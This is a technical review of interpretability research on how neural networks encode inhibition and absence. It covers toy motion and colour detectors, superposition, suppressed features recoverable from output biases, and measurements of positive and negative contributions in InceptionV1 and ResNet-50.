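Hesse and colleagues based a small network on the Hassenstein–Reichardt detector, a model of how flies see motion. Some fruit fly neurons respond to rightward motion, and leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator appears to grow, so its edges move in several directions at once. The inhibition keeps these neurons from responding to the predator as if it were moving to the right.

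The network receives two consecutive video frames. Its first layer compares neighbouring pixels across the frames and has two ReLU channels, L for left-to-right motion and R for right-to-left motion. The next layer combines them into two outputs, which the network averages over the whole picture:

rightward = L − R

two-way = 0.5L + 0.5R

Suppose any motion in the picture has a strength of 1. A left-to-right sequence gives 1 for the rightward output and 0.5 for the two-way output. A sequence with motion in both directions gives 0 for the rightward output and 1 for the two-way output. The larger output is correct in both cases.

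A complete explanation of the rightward output must say that L raises it and R lowers it. Hesse and colleagues applied Integrated Gradients to the left-to-right sequence and also looked up the patches that activate the output most. Both methods showed only left-to-right motion. The Integrated Gradients result is arithmetically correct, since R is 0 both in this sequence and in the blank baseline. But these results alone are not enough to distinguish this detector from one that responds to left-to-right motion regardless of what else moves.

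Non-target attribution, which explains an output on inputs from another class, revealed the missing inhibitor. When Hesse and colleagues explained the rightward output on the two-way sequence, right-to-left motion, which does inhibit that output, got a negative score. The least activating patch for the rightward output also showed right-to-left motion. For the two-way output, the least activating patch had an activation of 0, which correctly indicates no inhibitor, since neither of that output's weights is negative.

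### A classifier for green pixels

A hand-built network shows that an encoded absence can mislead these methods, but it doesn't show that training would produce one. Hesse and colleagues therefore trained a small network to detect whether an image contains a green pixel. Each image was 32 by 32 pixels and contained 8 to 12 coloured pixels made only of red and blue. Half of the 20,000 training images also had one green pixel. The network had two ReLU channels, two outputs ("green" and "no green") and no biases, and it processed each pixel separately before averaging. Training did not always succeed, so the results come from the best of five runs.

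In this run, the "no green" output had a positive weight from a channel that responds to red and blue, and a negative weight from a channel that responds to green. Red and blue pixels made the output positive, and adding a green pixel made it negative. An entirely black image also has no green pixel, but both outputs are 0 for it because the network has no biases. The output therefore encodes the absence of green only when other coloured pixels are present.

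Integrated Gradients attributed the "no green" output to the red and blue pixels, and the most activating patches highlighted the same colors. These pixels raise the output but are equally common in both classes. Both methods missed the green pixel, which is the only one that determines the class.

Hesse and colleagues also tried a counterfactual method, which looks for a patch that changes the network's decision when swapped between two images. The method correctly identified the green pixel, but it would identify the same pixel whether the network used the presence of green as evidence for one class, its absence as evidence for the other, or both.

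Non-target attribution gave the green pixel a negative score for "no green". Integrated Gradients could show this because no ReLU follows the output.

The method also gave red and blue pixels negative scores for the "green" output, which the design of the task would not have suggested, since these pixels carry no information about whether a green pixel is present. The weights confirmed the result, as those for the two outputs had opposite signs on the same channels. The lack of biases may explain this. The "green" output must stay below "no green" when there is no green pixel, and the roughly ten other coloured pixels in every image can act as a negative bias.

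Negative scores on images of another class could still come from some other difference between the classes. To check, Hesse and colleagues computed ordinary attributions for a left-to-right sequence and an image without green. They then inserted right-to-left motion into the sequence and a green pixel into the image, and computed the attributions again. The negative scores were much stronger after the insertion. They compared the maps by eye on single examples, but in networks this small one can already predict the result from the weights.

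### Conflicts planted in synthetic data

Dejl and colleagues tested CAFE, which keeps separate positive and negative scores for each input, on synthetic datasets with conflicting features. They controlled how the data were generated, so they knew in advance what the scores should be. They also tested it on automatically generated models whose workings they knew. CAFE with c = 1, the setting that counts cancelled contributions in full, did best in every experiment, ahead of even the slow methods that sample many versions of the input.

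The ranking of methods depends partly on how the expected scores are defined. For the heart-attack unit, CAFE with c = 1 gives the inhibiting symptom twice the score that Shapley values do, and both scores are correct under their own definitions. If the expected scores count cancelled effects in full, the test favours CAFE. Knowing how a network works is enough to prove that a score of zero or a wrong sign is misleading, but it doesn't determine how to divide credit between two inputs that interact.

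Attributions for the GELU unit mentioned earlier, an example from Dejl and colleagues, also have the wrong signs. Both of the unit's inputs rise from a reference value of 1 to 2. One input excites the unit strongly and the other inhibits it slightly more strongly, so the output moves only from −0.16 to about −0.05. If the exciting input alone had risen, the output would have been about 49.

| Method | Exciting input | Inhibiting input |
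|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −8.52 | 8.69 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale | −5.66 | 5.77 |
| DeepLIFT, RevealCancel | 24.56 | −24.44 |
| CAFE, c = 1, positive score | 49.16 | 0.16 |
| CAFE, c = 1, negative score | 0.05 | 49.16 |

Gradient times input and the Rescale rule reverse the signs because the unit's total input is to the left of GELU's dip, where the inhibiting input raises the output slightly. But that input also prevents a rise of about 49, which neither method accounts for. RevealCancel gives attributions with the right signs but only about half the right size.

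Dejl and colleagues also tested whether CAFE responds correctly when they change the amount of conflict in the data. They define a conflict score as the smaller of the inputs' total positive score and total negative score. They trained a model on data in which two correlated features both predicted the answer. The conflict score rose when they broke the correlation, so that the features disagreed more often, and fell when they removed one feature.

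Dejl and colleagues ran a similar test with images of two handwritten digits, one above the other, both of which indicated the label. Replacing the lower digit with a random digit lowered the network's highest class score about as much as replacing it with a picture of clothing. But the random digit tended to increase conflict between the network's internal features, as expected if the two halves of the image supported different answers. In both tests, the researchers knew which way the conflict should change, but not exactly how the trained network computed its answer.

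### Inhibition that saves space

In the motion detector and the green-pixel classifier, inhibition comes from something that should affect the answer. A network can also use inhibition to correct errors caused by the way it stores features. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks on two tasks that let them separate these two uses.

One task was to compute XOR for six independent pairs of inputs, with one output for each pair. The other was to compute the absolute values of six inputs. Each network had a single hidden layer of ReLU units, with 12, 10, 8 or 6 units. Twelve units are enough for an exact answer to either task. Each XOR can use an "or" unit and an "and" unit, and each absolute value can use the two units in

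abs(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Most inputs were zero most of the time, which made training difficult, so Hamblin and colleagues trained each size of network from 1,000 random seeds and kept the best one. The results therefore describe the best solutions found, which may differ from typical ones.

They then measured the total excitation E⁺ and total inhibition E⁻ that each output received through the hidden layer. In the absolute-value network with 12 hidden units, each input excited its own output and had no effect on the other five. No output received any inhibition. In the XOR network with 12 hidden units, when both inputs of a pair were on, the "or" unit strongly excited that pair's output and the "and" unit strongly inhibited it, cancelling the excitation. XOR therefore needs inhibition even when the hidden layer has enough units.

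In both kinds of network, reducing the number of hidden units made inputs excite and inhibit unrelated outputs, and these effects grew as the layer narrowed. In the absolute-value networks, excitation exceeded inhibition only at the correct output, so the other outputs stayed inactive and the answers were still good.

The explanation comes from *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues trained networks on the same absolute-value task. When features are sparse and the hidden layer is too narrow to give each one its own unit, training can store them in superposition. Other features then also excite a unit that reads out one feature, and the unit may need inhibition to cancel this interference.

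Three features stored in two units are enough to show the effect. Suppose a banana activates h₁, a violin activates h₂, and a truck activates both, each with a strength of 1. The next layer can read them out with

banana = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

violin = ReLU(h₂ − h₁)

truck = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

If only one of the three features is present, its output is 1 and the others are 0. A truck excites the banana output by 1 through h₁ and inhibits it by 1 through h₂. The two features are unrelated, and the inhibition only cancels an error that comes from storing three features in two units. With a third unit, each feature could have its own, and the truck would contribute nothing to the banana output.

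This kind of storage fails when features occur together. A banana and a violin set both h₁ and h₂ to 1, exactly as a truck does, so the network outputs a truck and neither of the other two. Hamblin and colleagues found the same weakness in their narrower trained networks, which made larger errors when more features were active. Their networks with 12 hidden units made no errors on any input. Training does little to remove these errors because they are rare. In the absolute-value task, each input is nonzero 1% of the time, so about 6% of training examples have exactly one active input and only about 0.15% have two or more.

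The table compares the truck with the two-unit XOR network described earlier, in which the "or" unit contributes 2 and the "and" unit −2.

| Case | E⁺ | E⁻ | Pre-activation | E⁺ and E⁻ with enough hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR output, both inputs on | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 and 2 |
| Banana output, truck alone | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

In both cases, the attribution scores show excitation and inhibition that cancel. Only the last column distinguishes the two cases, and filling it in requires knowing how a network with enough units would compute the answer. Hamblin and colleagues could fill it in because they had chosen the function. Nobody knows how an image classifier with enough units would compute a dog-head feature, so a search for maximally tense images may turn up irrelevant ones.

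An intervention would not settle the question either. Adding a violin to a picture of a banana lowers the banana output from 1 to 0, so the output encodes the absence of violins by Hesse and colleagues' definition. This does not mean that the network uses the absence of violins as evidence for bananas.

In superposition, a feature that shares its direction with many others should excite and inhibit many outputs at once, whereas the "and" unit in an XOR network with 12 hidden units affects only one output. Hamblin and colleagues used this idea to look for signs of superposition in a large image classifier.

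### A feature hidden behind a bias

*Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) examines what remains of a feature after training has silenced its output. The network is an autoencoder with 16 input features, each present 10% of the time with a strength between 0.2 and 1. A linear encoder compresses the features into four hidden dimensions, and 16 ReLU units, one for each feature, reconstruct them.

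In 100 of these models, the experimenters gave two features, A and B, exactly opposite directions in the hidden layer. They kept the encoder fixed and trained the output units to reconstruct the input. They then continued training with a penalty on B's output until that output was close to zero on nearly every input.

A and B lie on the same axis, so deleting B's direction also deletes A's. In a separate set of 30 such models, removing the axis raised the mean squared error for A from 0.020 to 0.046, while silencing B's output left it unchanged. When two directions are nearly opposite, a linear edit can remove one and preserve the other, but it has to amplify some other direction. If the cosine between the two is −0.9, the amplification is at least 1/√(1 − 0.81), or about 2.3.

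Samanta and colleagues used AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to test whether the silenced output could still detect B. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen input containing B scores higher than a randomly chosen input without B, with ties counted as half. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. A value below 0.5 means the detector tends to give higher scores to inputs without B.

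After suppression, the mean AUROC over the 100 models was 0.505. Restoring only the bias of B's output unit to its value before suppression raised the mean AUROC to 0.815. At a threshold that falsely flagged about 1% of inputs without B, the restored output detected 35.5% of inputs with B. Replacing B's output with the absolute value of its pre-activation made the output larger, but the AUROC was 0.159.

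To see why the sign matters, suppose that B at full strength adds 1 to its output unit's pre-activation, that A subtracts 1, and that suppression has lowered the bias from 0 to −1.5.

| Input | Pre-activation | Output | Output with the bias back at 0 | Absolute value of the pre-activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | −0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nothing | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A alone | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

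The pre-activation still ranks the three inputs correctly, but the ReLU outputs 0 for all of them. Raising the bias lifts the pre-activation for B above zero and leaves the others at or below zero. Taking the absolute value reverses the order, because the inputs that contain B have the pre-activations closest to zero. In all 100 models, B still raised its own pre-activation, and the absolute value gave a higher score to A alone than to B alone. The absolute value also gave a mean output of 0.766 when the input was empty.

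An AUROC of 0.159 is far from 0.5, so the absolute values still carry a lot of information about B. Reversing their order would give 0.841, slightly better than restoring the bias. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, as an absolute-value saliency map does. Someone who checked only whether the output had grown on inputs containing B would have counted this method as a success.

Even restoring the bias cannot recover everything, because the combined contribution of A and B to the hidden layer depends only on the difference between their strengths. That contribution is the same when A is 0.3 and B is absent as when A is 0.6 and B is 0.3, so no readout of that layer can give the right value of B for both inputs.

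Most of the suppression came from the bias. In the separate set of 30 models, the AUROC for B was 0.853 before suppression and 0.504 after. Restoring the bias alone raised it to 0.820, restoring the weights alone raised it to 0.557, and restoring both returned it to 0.853.

This complicates attribution, because when an input contains only B, the inhibition comes from the bias rather than from any input feature. Gradient times input scores every feature zero when applied to the silent output. When applied to the pre-activation, it gives B a positive score but does not explain the suppression, because it does not score biases. CAFE with c = 1 would give B a positive score and the bias a negative score of the same size.

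### When the encoder can change

The results so far depend on a fixed encoder, which keeps B's signal in the hidden layer whatever happens to the output. Samanta and colleagues repeated the suppression in the 30 models, this time letting the encoder train at the same rate as the output units. The length of B's direction in the hidden layer fell from 0.2 to 0.0023. Restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of only 0.501, because almost no signal was left to expose.

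A further experiment suggests that the encoder dropped B mainly because of training on the other outputs, not because of the penalty on B's output. Samanta and colleagues started from models with B already silenced and trained only the other 15 outputs. B's length still fell to 0.0025, but it stayed at exactly 0.2 when they also set B to zero in every training input. When they instead trained only B's output, including the penalty, B's length fell only to 0.176.

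B shrank because it interfered with the other features. Suppose B adds v to the hidden layer per unit of its strength, and the output for another feature C picks up k times that amount. B occurs independently of C, so it cannot help predict C and only adds noise, which raises the mean squared error for C by k²v² times the variance of B. Training can reduce this error by making v smaller. Samanta and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that the rest of the network stays fixed and that B does not affect which ReLUs are active. Their networks did not meet these conditions exactly, so the evidence that interference shrank B in those networks comes from the training experiment.

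A network can therefore reduce interference in at least two ways. It can cancel the unwanted signal with inhibition, as in the narrow absolute-value networks, or shrink the feature that causes it. Shrinking B does little harm once its output is silent, because keeping B then gives the network almost no benefit.

Even then, a trace of B remained in the hidden layer. The experimenters trained separate classifiers, called probes, to detect B from that layer. When the encoder could change, a linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.867 to 0.511, while that of a more flexible probe based on decision trees fell from 0.931 to 0.722, still well above chance. The remaining trace was fragile. Adding noise equal to 10% of the hidden layer's original size lowered the tree probe's AUROC to 0.502, about chance.

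An output can be inactive whether the feature's signal is almost intact or only a faint trace remains. Gradient-based scores for that output are zero in both cases, so they cannot distinguish a hidden feature from one that has nearly disappeared.

### How much depends on the design

Samanta and colleagues varied the design and found that the recovery was less general than the 100 models suggest. The angle between A and B made little difference. Restoring the bias gave a mean AUROC between 0.81 and 0.82 at all 15 angles tested, from opposite to perpendicular. But recovery mostly failed when they added another trainable ReLU layer before the output. The AUROC in these deeper models was 0.787 before suppression, 0.509 after it and only 0.538 with the bias restored, even though the first encoder stayed fixed.

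With GELU outputs, suppression reduced the typical size of B's output from 0.136 to 0.007 but hardly changed the AUROC, which went from 0.853 to 0.851, because GELU doesn't turn every negative pre-activation into the same number. In 30 ReLU models that had learned their own encoders, suppression lowered the mean AUROC from 0.795 to 0.540, and restoring the bias raised it to 0.658.

In a small transformer, raising the output bias for a suppressed token increased its mean probability from 0.0031 to 0.0035. Raising one token's score before a softmax increases that token's probability on every input, so Samanta and colleagues do not treat the increase as evidence that the model had recovered the feature. They also do not claim that language models forget in the same way.

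None of these experiments can show how often large trained models hide features, encode absences or use inhibition to cancel interference. Hesse and colleagues chose a task in which one class is defined by an absence, and Hamblin and colleagues chose the number of hidden units. The data also strongly affect the result, even when training is free to choose the directions. Samanta and colleagues trained 1,200 autoencoders this way and counted how often the directions for A and B ended up nearly opposite. This happened in 13 of 240 runs (5%) when A and B occurred independently, and in 116 of 240 (48%) when they never occurred together. Only the data differed, but preventing A and B from occurring together also made each slightly rarer, so the comparison does not isolate one cause. Nobody knows the corresponding statistics for the features of a large model.

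## Measurements of inhibition in trained networks

An image classifier such as InceptionV1 has millions of weights, and nobody knows in advance what should suppress each feature. Researchers have looked for inhibition in the weights and in the contributions those weights make when the network processes real photographs.

Hamblin and colleagues found that slightly more than half of the weights were negative in every ImageNet-trained model they examined. But training usually starts from random weights spread evenly around zero, so about half would be negative even in a network that had learned nothing. To find out what the negative weights do, researchers have to look at which units they connect.

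### Negative weights in InceptionV1

In 2020 and 2021 the online journal Distill published a series of articles on circuits in InceptionV1. A circuit is a group of features and the weights between them. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues examined how simpler curve detectors connect to the curve detectors in the next layer. Each connection is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, one for each nearby position in the picture. If both detectors prefer the same orientation, the grid has positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. If they prefer opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way lowers the later detector's pre-activation.

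In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) laid out these weights for four detectors spaced 90 degrees apart. The pattern of excitation and inhibition rotates with the preferred orientation, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the negative weights were left over from random initialisation. However, the researchers chose these four detectors because their weights are clean and evenly spaced, so other units may be less regular.

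The published grids of weights also ignore the ReLU in a small layer between the two sets of curve detectors, because they come from simply multiplying the weights on either side of it. Suppose a unit in that layer computes ReLU(a − b) and excites a curve detector in the second set with a weight of 2. Multiplying the weights gives b a weight of −2. But b can only reduce the excitation that a supplies, so it has no effect when a is 0.

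*Curve Detectors* calls this kind of effect capped inhibition and suggests that it may explain why curve detectors respond slightly to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the teeth of a comb. Lines parallel to the curve inhibit the units that detect the perpendicular ones. A repeating texture of parallel lines would then remove this extra excitation from the curve detector, but nothing more. The article offers several other explanations and does not choose among them.

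Inhibition can come from detectors of similar features, and colour detectors show this most clearly. In the units that Olah and colleagues selected, detectors of the same hue in the layer below excite a colour detector, detectors of slightly different hues inhibit it, and detectors of very different hues have almost no effect. In earlier layers, detectors of very different hues also inhibit it. Their explanation is that later layers already receive very different colours as separate signals, so the remaining inhibition acts on similar colours.

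Another circuit in InceptionV1 detects dog heads, with one pathway for heads that face left and another for heads that face right. The two pathways inhibit each other at each of three layers, and a later unit responds to heads facing either way. Olah and colleagues note that this resembles XOR, because evidence for both directions at once weakens both pathways.

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen units that respond to fine texture on one side and a smooth area on the other, as at the edge of a sharp object against a blurred background. The paper uses non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of weights with a few patterns, to group the units in the layers below. One group responds to fine texture and another to smooth areas. Wherever one group excites a high-low detector, the other inhibits it. Tests with artificial patterns confirmed what each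 group responds to. The paper also reports similar groups in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and a version of ResNet-50.

High-low detectors can inhibit later units in turn. One unit in the next layer has negative weights from these detectors at positions where an object should continue without a break, so a boundary there lowers the unit's pre-activation. The unit plausibly encodes the absence of a boundary, although the evidence comes only from the weights.

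The evidence on curve detectors goes beyond their weights. In *Curve Detectors*, one author sorted more than 800 photographs by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and opposing curves. These labels matched different ranges of one detector's activation. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) then built curve detectors with weights set by hand, and their responses to artificial curves approximated those of the trained detectors. The ideas read from the weights are therefore enough to produce a curve detector, but this comparison does not measure how much worse the detector would be without inhibition.

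### One curve detector on real photographs

Hamblin and colleagues measured excitation and inhibition of the same curve detector separately. For every image in the ImageNet validation set, they computed the total excitation E⁺ and total inhibition E⁻ that reach the centre of the detector's activation map from the preceding layer. They plotted each image as a point with these coordinates.

| Position in the plot | What the images show |
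|---|---|
| E⁺ far above E⁻ | A curve at the preferred orientation |
| E⁻ far above E⁺ | A curve at an opposing orientation |
| Both near zero | A patch of uniform colour |
| Both large | Tense images, in which excitation and inhibition largely cancel |

For this detector, E⁺ − E⁻ follows the pre-activation closely, since images with the same difference have nearly the same pre-activation. In the earlier, broader test on the class scores of several networks, the correlations looked the same whether they used the images' ranks or exact values. The correlation was lower in the version of the classifier VGG11 with batch normalization than in the version without it. The original InceptionV1 has no batch normalization, which makes it a favourable network for this method, but many later classifiers, including ResNet-50, use it.

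A heatmap alone can explain a tense image only if excitation and inhibition come from different places in the image. Hamblin and colleagues looked for such images by finding heatmaps that contain both a value in the top 1% and a value in the bottom 1%.

### Pictures of excitation and inhibition

For tense images where both effects come from the same place, Hamblin and colleagues needed another way to tell them apart. They generate two pictures for each image, one for its excitation and one for its inhibition. The method has four steps:

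1. From the images whose pre-activation is less than half a standard deviation below zero, choose one of the ten with the largest E⁺ + E⁻.
2. Split its attribution scores into a list of the positive ones, S⁺, and a list of the sizes of the negative ones, S⁻.
3. Adjust the pixels of a picture until the activations in the earlier layer match the pattern in S⁺.
4. Do the same for S⁻.

The result is called an attribution inversion if the process starts from random noise, and an accentuation if it starts from the photograph. An accentuation exaggerates the parts of the photograph that excite or inhibit the feature.

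Matching the pattern requires some care. If h is the list of activations that the new picture produces and S is the target pattern, the quantity to maximize is

(h · S)ᵖ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖S‖)ᵖ

The score is the dot product of h and S multiplied by the p-th power of the cosine between them. Suppose S is (1, 0) and p is 2. Activations of (10, 10) have a dot product of 10 with S, but half of that pattern is unrelated to the target, so the score is only 5. Activations of (8, 0) have a dot product of 8 and also a score of 8. To score well, a picture must therefore activate the target pattern strongly, which raises the dot product, and activate little else, which keeps the cosine high.

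The resulting pictures affect the feature as intended. Hamblin and colleagues tested 20 random units across five layers of InceptionV1, using ten tense images for each unit. Optimizing towards S⁺ raised the unit's pre-activation and optimizing towards S⁻ lowered it, which confirms that the inhibitory picture contains something that inhibits the unit. The test does not show that removing the corresponding detail from the original photograph would make the unit fire, and a person still has to work out what the picture depicts.

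An inversion explains only one photograph, so Hamblin and colleagues built a feature attribution atlas to give an overview of a feature. From 100,000 ImageNet training images, they took the 10,000 with the largest attributions for the feature. They arranged these images with UMAP, an algorithm that places similar lists of numbers close together on a flat map, so that neighbouring images excite or inhibit the feature for similar reasons. They then divided the map into a grid, averaged the attributions in each cell and generated a picture from each average. Each picture's border colour shows the pre-activation that the picture itself produces.

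The useful part of an atlas is the region where excitation and inhibition meet. Hamblin and colleagues used this region to work out what the negative weights do in the unit described earlier, which is inhibited by smooth patterns.

The atlas loses some detail by averaging within each cell. If a lower unit contributes +3 on one image and −3 on another in the same cell, the average is 0 and that unit disappears from the picture. The pictures also use the absolute values of the averages, so exciting and inhibiting patterns can appear together with nothing to distinguish them.

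### What people can infer from exciting images

In the human experiment described at the start, people predicted inhibiting images better in the first layer than in later ones. A difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p ≈ 0.00001), but several details of the experiment affect how to interpret it.

Hamblin and colleagues sorted the activations in each layer into 1,000 clusters and used the centres of 15 clusters, rather than single units, as features, because earlier work had found such directions especially easy for people to interpret. Participants also learned the correct answer after every trial. Both choices should have made the task easier, so the poor results in later layers are unlikely to come from a bad choice of features or from confusion about the task.

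The seven wrong answers in each trial were plausible because they showed clear objects instead of blank backgrounds. They came from images that activate the layer strongly overall but affect the feature only modestly. Participants could not choose the same image twice, so someone who had already found the exciting image had a one in eight chance of guessing the inhibiting one.

The experiment set a demanding task because participants saw only images that excite a feature and had to imagine what would inhibit it. In other studies of this type, participants see examples of both kinds and then sort new images. A person might recognise what a feature's inhibiting images have in common after seeing several of them, even if nobody could have guessed it from the exciting ones. Researchers still disagree about how informative inhibiting images are.

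### Features that share the same images

Hamblin and colleagues also looked for signs of superposition in InceptionV1. If its features share units, as they do in the small networks, an image containing one feature should produce large attributions for many features in the next layer, including unrelated ones.

They measured this with a uniqueness score. Take n features from a layer, and for each feature i collect a set Xᵢ of m images. The score is the number of different images in all the sets together, divided by the number there would be if none were repeated:

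U = |X₁ ∪ X₂ ∪ … ∪ Xₙ| / (nm)

For example, 20 sets of 100 images, one set per feature, can contain up to 2,000 different images. If they contain only 500, U is 0.25. If all 20 sets are identical, U is 1/20, its lowest possible value.

For 20 random units per layer, the images that most excited each unit were almost all different, and U stayed close to 1 at every depth. When images were instead chosen for the largest total attribution from the preceding layer, U fell substantially in the deeper layers. It fell in the same way for features found by clustering. Some images were among the 100 with the largest attributions for at least 15 of the 20 features.

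Hamblin and colleagues consider two explanations. The shared images may contain features in superposition, or they may contain many different features, each relevant to different units. They favour superposition because the images tend to show one obvious thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because one object can contain many features. A dog's face has eyes, fur, ears and a snout, and InceptionV1 detects such parts separately before combining them. The network also has to distinguish more than a hundred breeds of dog. It may therefore be useful for many of its deeper units to be activated or inhibited by dog faces, in which case the inhibition is functional.

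The overall strength of an image's activations is a third possible explanation. Suppose one feature has weights of 1 and −1 from two lower units, and another has weights of 2 and −1. An image that sets both lower units to 5 gives the features total attributions of 10 and 15, while an image that sets both to 1 gives 2 and 3. The first image ranks higher for both features just because it activates the lower layer more strongly. This affects the images that most excite a feature less, because positive and negative contributions partly cancel in the feature's activation but not in its total attribution. Dividing each image's attributions by the overall size of its activations would help separate this effect from superposition.

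Comparing two measures of total attribution gives some further evidence. The L1 norm sums the absolute values of the scores, while the L2 norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Four scores of 1 have an L1 norm of 4 and an L2 norm of 2, while a single score of 2 has an L1 and L2 norm of 2. The L1 norm is therefore larger relative to the L2 norm when attribution is spread over many units. Hamblin and colleagues found that the L2 norm gave somewhat higher uniqueness in the deeper layers, as they would expect under superposition. Doubling an image's activations doubles both norms, so overall strength alone cannot explain the difference between them. But an image with many ordinary features would also have widely spread attributions.

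They based their prediction on the assumption that superposition is less common in early layers, where features such as edges appear in most pictures, but it still occurs there. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found additional curve detectors that were not visible in any single unit. The autoencoders also split some units that respond to several unrelated things into simpler features. A high uniqueness score in an early layer therefore does not mean that all the inhibition there is free of interference.

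### How common conflicts are

The studies of InceptionV1 describe particular units or samples of 20 units. Dejl and colleagues report an average over whole networks for the tabular models they used to test CAFE, with 49% of units in conflict in multilayer perceptrons. Their figure for FT-Transformers is 30%.

The paper counted inactive units with nonzero inputs on each model's test set, instead of testing each unit against the paper's definition of conflict. The table compares this count with the definition for four ReLU units, all with a = b = 1 and a reference of zero.

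| Unit | Output | Size of the conflict | Included in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(0.9a − b) | 0 | 0.9 | Yes |
| ReLU(2a − b) | 1 | 1 | No |
| ReLU(−a − b) | 0 | None | Yes |
| ReLU(0.01a − b) | 0 | 0.01 | Yes |

The second unit has the largest conflict, but the count excludes it because the unit is active. This makes sense if the aim is to count only conflicts that gradient-based methods miss, since those methods do show inhibition in active units. But the exclusion makes the count too low as an estimate of all conflicts.

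The third unit makes the count too high because nothing excites it, so there is nothing to reverse. Such cases are probably rare in wide layers. If a unit has ten active inputs that are equally likely to excite or inhibit it, the chance that all ten inhibit it is about one in a thousand.

The fourth unit points to a bigger problem, because it meets the definition even though its inhibition cancels almost no excitation. The curve detector in InceptionV1 is silent in 89% of cases, and this method would count a patch of uniform colour the same as a tense image if some unit in the layer below were slightly active. Negative biases add more cases, because Dejl and colleagues treat biases as extra inputs. A unit whose excitation is below its threshold is therefore also in conflict, even if no other input suppresses it.

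The 49% figure is also close to what an untrained network would produce. With random weights symmetric around zero and no biases, each pre-activation is equally likely to be negative or positive, so about half of the units are silent, and nearly all of these receive both excitation and inhibition. The count therefore supports the claim that gradient-based methods give zero scores to a large share of units, but it is weak evidence that training creates conflicts or that the conflicts affect the network's output. Comparing the average size of the cancelled excitation in trained and untrained networks would be more informative.

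### Positive and negative contributions in ResNet-50

Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) measured the size of positive and negative contributions throughout ResNet-50 in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*. Their method, CODEC, applies Integrated Gradients to the units inside the network. It fades each image in from a baseline in ten steps. At each step, it multiplies the change in a unit's activation by the gradient of the class score with respect to that unit, then adds up the products across steps. A layer's contributions add up to the change in the class score, apart from the error of using only ten steps. CODEC therefore does not rely on the simpler sum that batch normalization disrupted in VGG11.

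Melander and colleagues used the highest class score for each image. For every channel, they added up the positive contributions to that score over all positions in the image and, separately, the negative ones. They did this for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and compared the averages across channels.

In early layers, channels with large positive contributions also had large negative ones, but this correlation weakened with depth. In an invented example, three early channels might have positive and negative totals of 50 and 48, 30 and 29, and 10 and 11, and three late channels 9 and 1, 1 and 8, and 5 and 0. Each of these late channels mostly supports the predicted class or mostly counts against it.

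Melander and colleagues suggest that early features such as edges and textures are strongly correlated between neighbouring positions, so channels need contributions of both signs to remove the redundancy. They compare this to retinal cells that respond to the difference between a spot and its surroundings. A simpler cause may also play a part, which is that some channels are more active than others. Early layers of ResNet-50 have many more positions than late ones, and a channel active at many positions can build up large totals of both signs, which would be enough to produce a correlation.

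These measurements attribute the highest class score, which limits what they show about suppression. Any negative contributions to that score were too weak to prevent the prediction. If inhibition kept "banana" from winning on a picture of a duck, it would appear only in an attribution for the "banana" score. Integrated Gradients can also miss inhibition inside the network, as it does for the heart-attack unit.

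CODEC then uses a sparse autoencoder to express the contributions as combinations of a few groups of channels that act together, called modes. To test a mode, Melander and colleagues chose the one most correlated with a class, set its most heavily weighted channels to zero and measured the network's accuracy. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two most correlated modes, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. When they kept only the selected channels instead, the network could recognise black widows but little else.

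Melander and colleagues repeated the test across the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Modes based on contributions identified the necessary channels more reliably than modes based on activations, and removing fewer channels was enough to disable a class. The removals became much more effective between the sixth and seventh blocks of the network. These results support CODEC, but they concern excitation, because the modes were built from positive contributions only. The paper leaves negative contributions to future work.

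In the deeper half of a vision transformer, removing the channels that were most active for a class reduced accuracy on other classes more than on the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that these channels represent the class while opposing it in the output, as some inhibitory neurons do. If the channels inhibited the class, removing them should raise its score, but comparing how much accuracy each class lost does not test this.

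In *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) removed the least important connections from AlexNet for each ImageNet category, treating positive and negative connections separately to preserve the balance between them. The resulting circuits needed only 6% of the original network and were 2% more accurate than it. This suggests that a good circuit needs both kinds of connection. It is unclear how much preserving the balance helped, because the new method also changed how many connections it removed from each layer, and the reported improvement combines the effects of both changes.

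### Causes that occur together

Scores for internal units do not identify which part of a photograph caused the inhibition. Suppose a unit in an earlier layer is active on photographs of ducks and reduces the pre-activation of a banana unit by 3. If every duck in the dataset has an eye, feathers and water around it, the score is −3 whichever of these activates the earlier unit. To find out which one does, an experimenter has to change one and keep the others.

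A dataset may also lack photographs that combine a suppressor with something that excites the unit. In that case, the measurements cannot show whether the suppressor would silence the unit.

Removing an inhibitor can also have effects that its score does not predict. Between neighbouring layers, the effect is easy to calculate because the pre-activation is a weighted sum. Across several layers, the removal may turn other ReLU units on or off, and a gradient on the original photograph accounts only for the units that were active then. If turning off an eye detector also activates a feather detector that inhibits the banana unit just as strongly, the banana unit stays inactive.

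## Interventions that test what suppresses a feature

To test whether a duck's eye or its feathers suppress a banana unit, an experimenter can add an eye to a photograph of a banana and see whether the unit's value falls. The banana already excites the unit, so there is activation to suppress, and adding the eye without feathers or water keeps their effects separate from the eye's.

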